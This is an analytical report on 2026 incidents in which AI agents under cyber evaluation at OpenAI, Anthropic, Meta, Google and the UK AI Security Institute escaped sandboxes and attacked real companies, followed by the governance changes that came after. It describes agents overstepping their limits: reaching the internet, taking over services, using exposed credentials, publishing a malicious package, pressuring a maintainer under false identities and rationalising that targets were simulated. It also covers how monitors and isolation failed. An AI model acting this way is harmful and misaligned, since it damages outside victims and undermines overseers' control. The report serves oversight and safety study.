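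The design of the test made this more likely. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. An agent facing an impossible task had no approved way to give up, and many tried increasingly risky approaches. Many had already obtained the right answer by cheating but kept attacking, which did not improve their scores, because they misunderstood how OpenAI would score the answer. A reviewer could have asked beforehand what an agent should do when it is stuck, even without knowing the weak points in the isolation.

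### Who let the test continue

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and fixed the known weaknesses. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

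OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or what it meant. The team that saw the messages in May did not set the conditions for restarting the tests in July, and the people who restarted the tests thought they were fixing a security fault. A review board is meant to compare such observations, but it can do so only if someone reports them.

The Safety Advisory Group's formal role would not have ensured this. The group receives the results of tests like ExploitGym and can ask for more, but the framework does not require it to approve the conditions under which staff run them. The High threshold does require safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment". A test with more than a thousand agents was large, but OpenAI could regard it as an evaluation rather than a deployment. On that reading, the group would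 not review a model until after the test, which in this case was the dangerous part.

OpenAI had identified this danger in general terms more than a year earlier, in the 2025 text of its framework, which is mainly about what to do before release. The text warns that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk. It lists limits on internet access and tests of whether models can escape among the possible safeguards.

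The human decisions received less outside scrutiny than the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of METR's report. They studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they noted.

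That period begins on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the sightings in May, the decision of 27 June, and the repairs of 5 and 6 July, the points at which a person could have stopped the tests before anyone outside OpenAI suffered serious damage. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, criticises OpenAI's own report for containing essentially no reasoning by its employees. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and says it is separately reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents.

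At the end of the public account of the incident, OpenAI wrote that it would discuss the matter with the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee once it had completed its review. The two bodies could then recommend changes for the next test.

### The legal side: other people's systems

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. The next day OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face and informed the company, and on 21 July it told the public. The agents had also entered the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud provider, and an account at another, unnamed service. In May, agents in a separate training run had used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face, but OpenAI has no evidence that this was linked to the July break-in.

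The hospital's lawyer asked for a list of machines that the security tool was allowed to access. A similar list for ExploitGym would have helped the staff who read the alerts, though it would not have contained the agents, which got past much stronger barriers. If the written scope of a test ends at the company's own network, any use of an outsider's account is a reason to stop the test and call a lawyer, even if the agent has done no visible damage.

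After a breach, lawyers have to work out which authorities the company must inform. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach. OpenAI's governance framework shows why this is uncertain, because it applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases where the risk comes from getting around oversight. The July incident fits that description rather well, but a company could still argue that the rules don't cover a prototype it never placed on the market. If that argument succeeds, the duty to report depends on the model's commercial status rather than on what the model did to another company's servers.

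### Pauses in training

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. Engineers then examined each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI also locked away the prototype's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese said staff could not continue a training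 run until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

The new monitoring rules also make a pause the default response to a serious alert. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff traced a real alert to the agents and let the test continue. Under the August rule, an alert of that severity would lead to a pause without the person on call having to argue for one.

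OpenAI previously monitored the work it considered riskiest, such as internal use of its most advanced models, but not every run in which a model used tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now monitors all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which may help explain why OpenAI had not done this before.

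OpenAI tested the new system on a recording of the July incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring.

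On 20 September, a research model in training got past the network isolation and reached the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, adds that the model gained only limited access and that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Detection had plainly improved since June, but isolation had failed again two months after OpenAI began to strengthen it.

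### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

While OpenAI was dealing with the break-in, it was testing its next flagship model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before from several days of test results and expert assessments. From then on, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools, and much of the research involving the model stopped until it could meet stricter security rules.

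On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The company released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and said OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

This sequence is hard to reconcile with the framework's wording. At the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text contains no such standard, and OpenAI said there that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. By mid-August the company was promising to "evolve" the framework, and on 3 September it released the model with the 2025 text apparently still in force.

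OpenAI can answer that the rule requires it to specify safeguards, not to publish them in a particular document, and that its August announcements describe many of them. It also tightened its controls when it could not rule out the Critical level, without waiting for proof. But some training and evaluation of Astra continued in August under the stricter rules, so development never halted completely. Outsiders also have no written Critical standard to compare with Astra's protections, so they have to take OpenAI's word that the safeguards were enough in the only case so far where the framework's strictest requirements applied.

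OpenAI limited the release mainly by restricting who could use which abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. This approach relies on the framework's argument from trust, which holds only if OpenAI vets its customers well and nobody steals their accounts.

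On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes the case for giving such a model to defenders. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Firefox's maker rated as high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Defenders can repair such flaws only if they learn of them. The first users were selected customers in a programme for authorised security work. OpenAI planned to admit all approved customers of that programme within weeks, which would enlarge the group that has to be trustworthy.

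OpenAI also found new uses for the original model. On 29 September, according to the change log, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's safety documentation about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Under the framework, a significant new feature calls for a new review if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI describes dots as built on existing abilities, which would support relying on the earlier assessment. However, an always-on agent has more time to go wrong between human checks, even if the model is the same.

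### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, the same kind of failure the agents had shown in July. OpenAI has since referred to the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November.

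This is the best public example of an OpenAI review that changed the outcome before customers were exposed. The company gave up a planned product because of its own test results, while competitors were releasing theirs. But the decision came within about a week of the September incident, while training of the most capable models was paused, and news of another escape probably made executives easier to persuade. An incident also contributed to the limits on Astra. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and evidence about the model's abilities as reasons for its August measures, although that evidence alone would have required stronger safeguards.

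OpenAI had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet in May, but it made broader changes to testing only after the agents had broken into other companies. It then extended monitoring to all evaluations with tools, strengthened isolation and made a pause the default response. These changes needed no new scientific knowledge, but they took computing power and time, which OpenAI was more willing to commit after July. Anthropic, a competitor, reviewed its own earlier tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found similar breaches.

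It is also unclear how much the Safety Advisory Group contributed. OpenAI's statement of 18 August on the pauses doesn't mention the group. There is no public case of the group objecting to a release the executives wanted, which would show much more about its influence. The executives may always have agreed with the group. It is equally possible that members avoid making recommendations they expect the executives to reject, particularly since the framework requires members to disrupt the company's plans as little as they safely can.

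### A framework under revision

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. On 29 September the company published guidelines for safer training that include more careful checks of training data, records that agents cannot alter, and automatic pauses when monitors detect a serious problem. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

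The guidelines describe safety cases as a goal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. Before a training run, researchers would have to argue that the model could not escape or that someone would stop it in time, and a reviewer could challenge the weakest step. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in other industries, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

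The November document extends review to the stages where the trouble began. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Staff's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee has oversight. The word "may" leaves open whether the group sees every determination. Seeing them all could let it object to a dangerous test before the test starts, but if staff choose which ones to bring, the group could miss another case like ExploitGym, much as the joint board with Microsoft missed the tests in India.

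OpenAI has asked other developers to accept a similar principle. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report, the company wants leading developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each new threshold of ability. They would first have to prove that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. Common rules would also reduce the commercial disadvantage of waiting. OpenAI's release of Astra would have been a useful precedent if the company had first published the Critical standard that the model had to meet.

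## Security tests that reached real companies

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests for similar incidents. It stopped all cyber tests the same day because some transcripts suggested that its model, Claude, had reached the internet. By the next day it had found three organisations whose systems Claude had entered without permission. Meta, Google and the UK government's AI Security Institute later acknowledged incidents of their own.

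Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises. A tester hides secret information, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. As in OpenAI's test, they usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for attacks, so the test network alone has to contain the model.

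### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access. In all six, Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

In the first incident, the fictional target company had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, the model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued. The model also deleted records. The July account did not mention this, but Anthropic reported it in a longer assessment in September.

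Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident by publishing a harmful software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company not involved in the test, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that the internet was simulated.

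In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding the target was real. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The AI agent Anthropic used for its first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, the organisation that had examined OpenAI's agents. According to Anthropic, the model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Many of OpenAI's agents had faced a similar problem.

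Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring, though Claude was checking the work of other Claude models. In a separate test, Anthropic found that one of its monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the tool to treat everything as simulated.

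### The contractor that four developers shared

Irregular, a security-testing firm based in Tel Aviv, built the test environments. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also ran the tests behind Meta's incident and one that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August, which was separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Irregular ran Google's tests too.

Irregular's undated post *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how one of the scenarios went wrong. The model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name, and their usual check for real companies missed a little-known website. The instructions gave the internal addresses of the model's target, and in the vast majority of runs the model kept to them. But internet access was on, and in a few runs the model targeted the real site.

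Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results from thousands of simulations, which leaves little time to read transcripts. Automated monitoring is also difficult because the logs of a hacking test contain many attacks, nearly all of them permitted. Despite these problems, someone could have checked the internet connection before the first run.

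Irregular traces the disclosed incidents to a single scenario, while Anthropic says each of its first three involved a different scenario. Irregular may be counting only the mistake with the company name, while Anthropic may be counting every test with an open connection. The difference matters in practice because correcting the name in one scenario would leave the connections in the others open.

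Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who said the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had changed the hacked company's internal systems. Irregular said the problem was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

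The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) describes how, in one test, Google's Gemini model guessed a password at a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In two other tests, Gemini found login details already exposed online and used them to enter real companies' systems. The tests took place in May, and Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, but the public learned of the breaches only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

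Google said it did not need to disclose the incident because the model had caused no damage and had stopped when it detected its mistake. It compared the episode to a bug bounty programme, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). But companies that run such programmes invite outsiders to look for flaws and tell them the rules beforehand, and Google has not claimed that the three companies had invited anyone.

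Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had "acted appropriately". Gemini had already entered the systems by the time it stopped, though stopping was better than carrying on. It may also have stopped partly by luck. When Anthropic reran its research model from earlier points in the third incident, the model kept attacking in most runs. Google would need similar reruns to show that Gemini stops reliably.

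After the disclosures, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It reportedly plans to restore access only when it has a new process for containing the models. Cutting off access is the simplest fix, but Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do.

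### The UK institute left the internet on

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing an old simulated network with a new one. It did 122 runs with seven models on the two networks, with the developers' cyber filters switched off.

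Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in the same run. About a fifth of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort.

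That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, who refused the code. The agent also sent files to other people, one of whom suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases this had depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier.

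AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute was not monitoring the test itself. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, less capable models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The test conditions had stayed the same while the models improved, so AISI would have needed a rule requiring a new review for more capable models.

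The difficulty of the task contributed too. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

One in 12 AISI runs went wrong, compared with roughly one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first search. These rates can't show which tests were more dangerous, or by how much, because they were counted differently. Anthropic's total covered a wide range of evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet, including many that probably gave it no reason to. AISI counted runs of one hard exercise with a deliberately open connection. It also included failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only runs in which the model got into someone's systems.

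### Who set the limits and who checked them

| Test | Limits given to the model | Internet access | Check of the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic told it that it had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. | On by mistake | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until July. |
| Meta | Not stated | On by mistake; Meta blames Irregular | Not stated |
| Google | Irregular set the task; any other limits are not stated. | On by mistake | Not stated |
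| AISI | AISI set the task but gave no explicit rules for behaviour online. | On deliberately | AISI knew about the access but had not reassessed the risk. |

Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It says both companies could have tested the connection beforehand, watched the runs live or read the logs more thoroughly. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that the earlier process let the two sides assume different things. Each company may have failed to check the network because it thought the other had sealed it.

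Anthropic, Irregular and AISI don't mention a legal review before the tests of who had authority over systems outside the test environment. The press reports on Meta and Google don't mention one either. Lawyers may have reviewed the contracts or test plans privately, but nothing published shows that they considered what would happen if a model reached a stranger's computer.

Such a review would not have taken long. Anthropic could let Irregular use its model, and Irregular could let the model attack Irregular's own machines, but neither could authorize an attack on anyone else's. A lawyer would have asked for the same kind of list as the hospital's lawyer, naming the systems whose owners had agreed to the test. The contract could also have specified who would warn an outside victim and how soon.

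The lawyer would have had more to do at AISI, where agents were supposed to go online. Downloading a tool is usually permitted, but creating accounts in false names may break a website's rules. Most of the activity took place on GitHub, which confirmed that some of the actions violated its terms. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute's technical report says the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". If a lawyer had asked what the agents were allowed to do there, someone might have written those rules.

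### Written limits and enforced limits

Suppose a review board approves a test on the written condition that the model may attack only ten machines. The test network enforces that limit if it blocks traffic to every other address, whatever the model tries. An engineer can check this before the first run by trying to open an ordinary website from inside the network. If the page loads, the model could reach machines outside the ten, and the test is not the one the board approved.

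The engineer has to repeat the check whenever someone changes the setup, and even an unchanged test can become unsafe. Irregular points out that people constantly register new website names, so a real company may start using a fictional company's name after the test's designers have checked it.

Anthropic's prompt told Claude that there was no internet access, but did not forbid Claude from using the internet. When the statement turned out to be false, it also gave Claude a reason to treat real websites as part of the simulation. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead.

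In July, Anthropic thought that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Anthropic later reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, and the results support this more for some models than others. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Making the simulation less plausible did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although the model acknowledged more often that it might cause real harm, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

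Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the figures may overstate the danger on the real internet. But 30% is still far too high to rely on a written scope alone.

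These results changed Anthropic's view of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, largely because Claude kept referring to a simulation in its written reasoning. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. It still thinks none of them would have happened if the test networks had been isolated as planned.

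Enforced limits can also fail. OpenAI's agents, for example, used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their test environment. A written scope still helps when this happens, because the logs of a hacking test can look the same whether the agent is attacking a permitted machine or a stranger's, unless the monitor has a list of the permitted machines.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's central safety document is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company also publishes Risk Reports and a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The roadmap defines security as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of Anthropic's models, and puts harm that models cause on their own under alignment. A contractor's badly configured test network doesn't fit neatly into either category.

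Anthropic started searching its transcripts because of OpenAI's disclosure. In its accounts from July and August, it did not describe the search as required by the policy. Its Risk Report of 14 August raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The higher rating was not a response to the incidents, because the report covered the period up to 15 July, before Anthropic knew of them.

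Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the practical changes. Anthropic had paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones, but had resumed both by that date. It now uses software that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to leave a test environment. If the software finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

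Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or updated monitoring software. Anthropic looked at training because, in simulations, a model it had deliberately trained on 80 environments that allowed cheating broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. None of the models Anthropic had already released misbehaved to the same degree.

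Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now meet several conditions, or at least Anthropic has asked them all to commit to these:

- The test runs without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the runs begin, the tester has the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
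- The tester confirms that the task can be solved.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, and monitoring software that knows these limits ends any run that breaks them.

Most of these conditions directly address something that went wrong in the incidents, but none requires a lawyer to confirm that the owner of each target has agreed to the test. Anthropic has made the checks stricter without explaining in the post who must approve a test, who can refuse one, or who decides when a partner hasn't met the conditions.

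In an effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Most of the teams had met their targets by early summer. By then, Claude had broken into outside systems at least twice, in January and April, and nobody had noticed. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by contractors.

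In Anthropic's earlier review of training environments, automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, so the models kept training in those environments. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

### Questions from outside

METR agreed to investigate all four Anthropic incidents, with broader access than it had at OpenAI. It can read transcripts from outside the incident periods and interview employees, who may share confidential information. METR could therefore look into why nobody checked the network, as well as why the models behaved as they did. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. AISI also plans an independent review by METR, but was still working out the scope when it published its report.

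Anthropic found the transcripts that led it to the fourth incident while preparing material for METR, so the prospect of outside scrutiny had an effect before the investigation began.

US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta on 7 August to ask whether the teams behind the test had followed all internal approval and review procedures, who at Meta may approve running a model with fewer safeguards, and whether staff had watched the test live. She set a deadline of 7 September for a written reply.

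Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic again on 2 September to complain that its earlier reply had not fully answered most of his questions, including when staff must report an incident to the company's leaders. He also objected that, because Anthropic had not released the logs, outsiders could not test its claim that its ordinary safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Anthropic's September assessment partly addresses his complaints. It includes the full Mythos 5 transcript and reports that the cyber filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents.

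Casar had also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and the company has since reported a fourth. He asked whether anyone had collected the network logs from the tests and, if so, whose job it was to read them. Irregular says it reviewed the relevant logs after a customer raised the problem. Neither company's account names anyone responsible for reading them during the tests.
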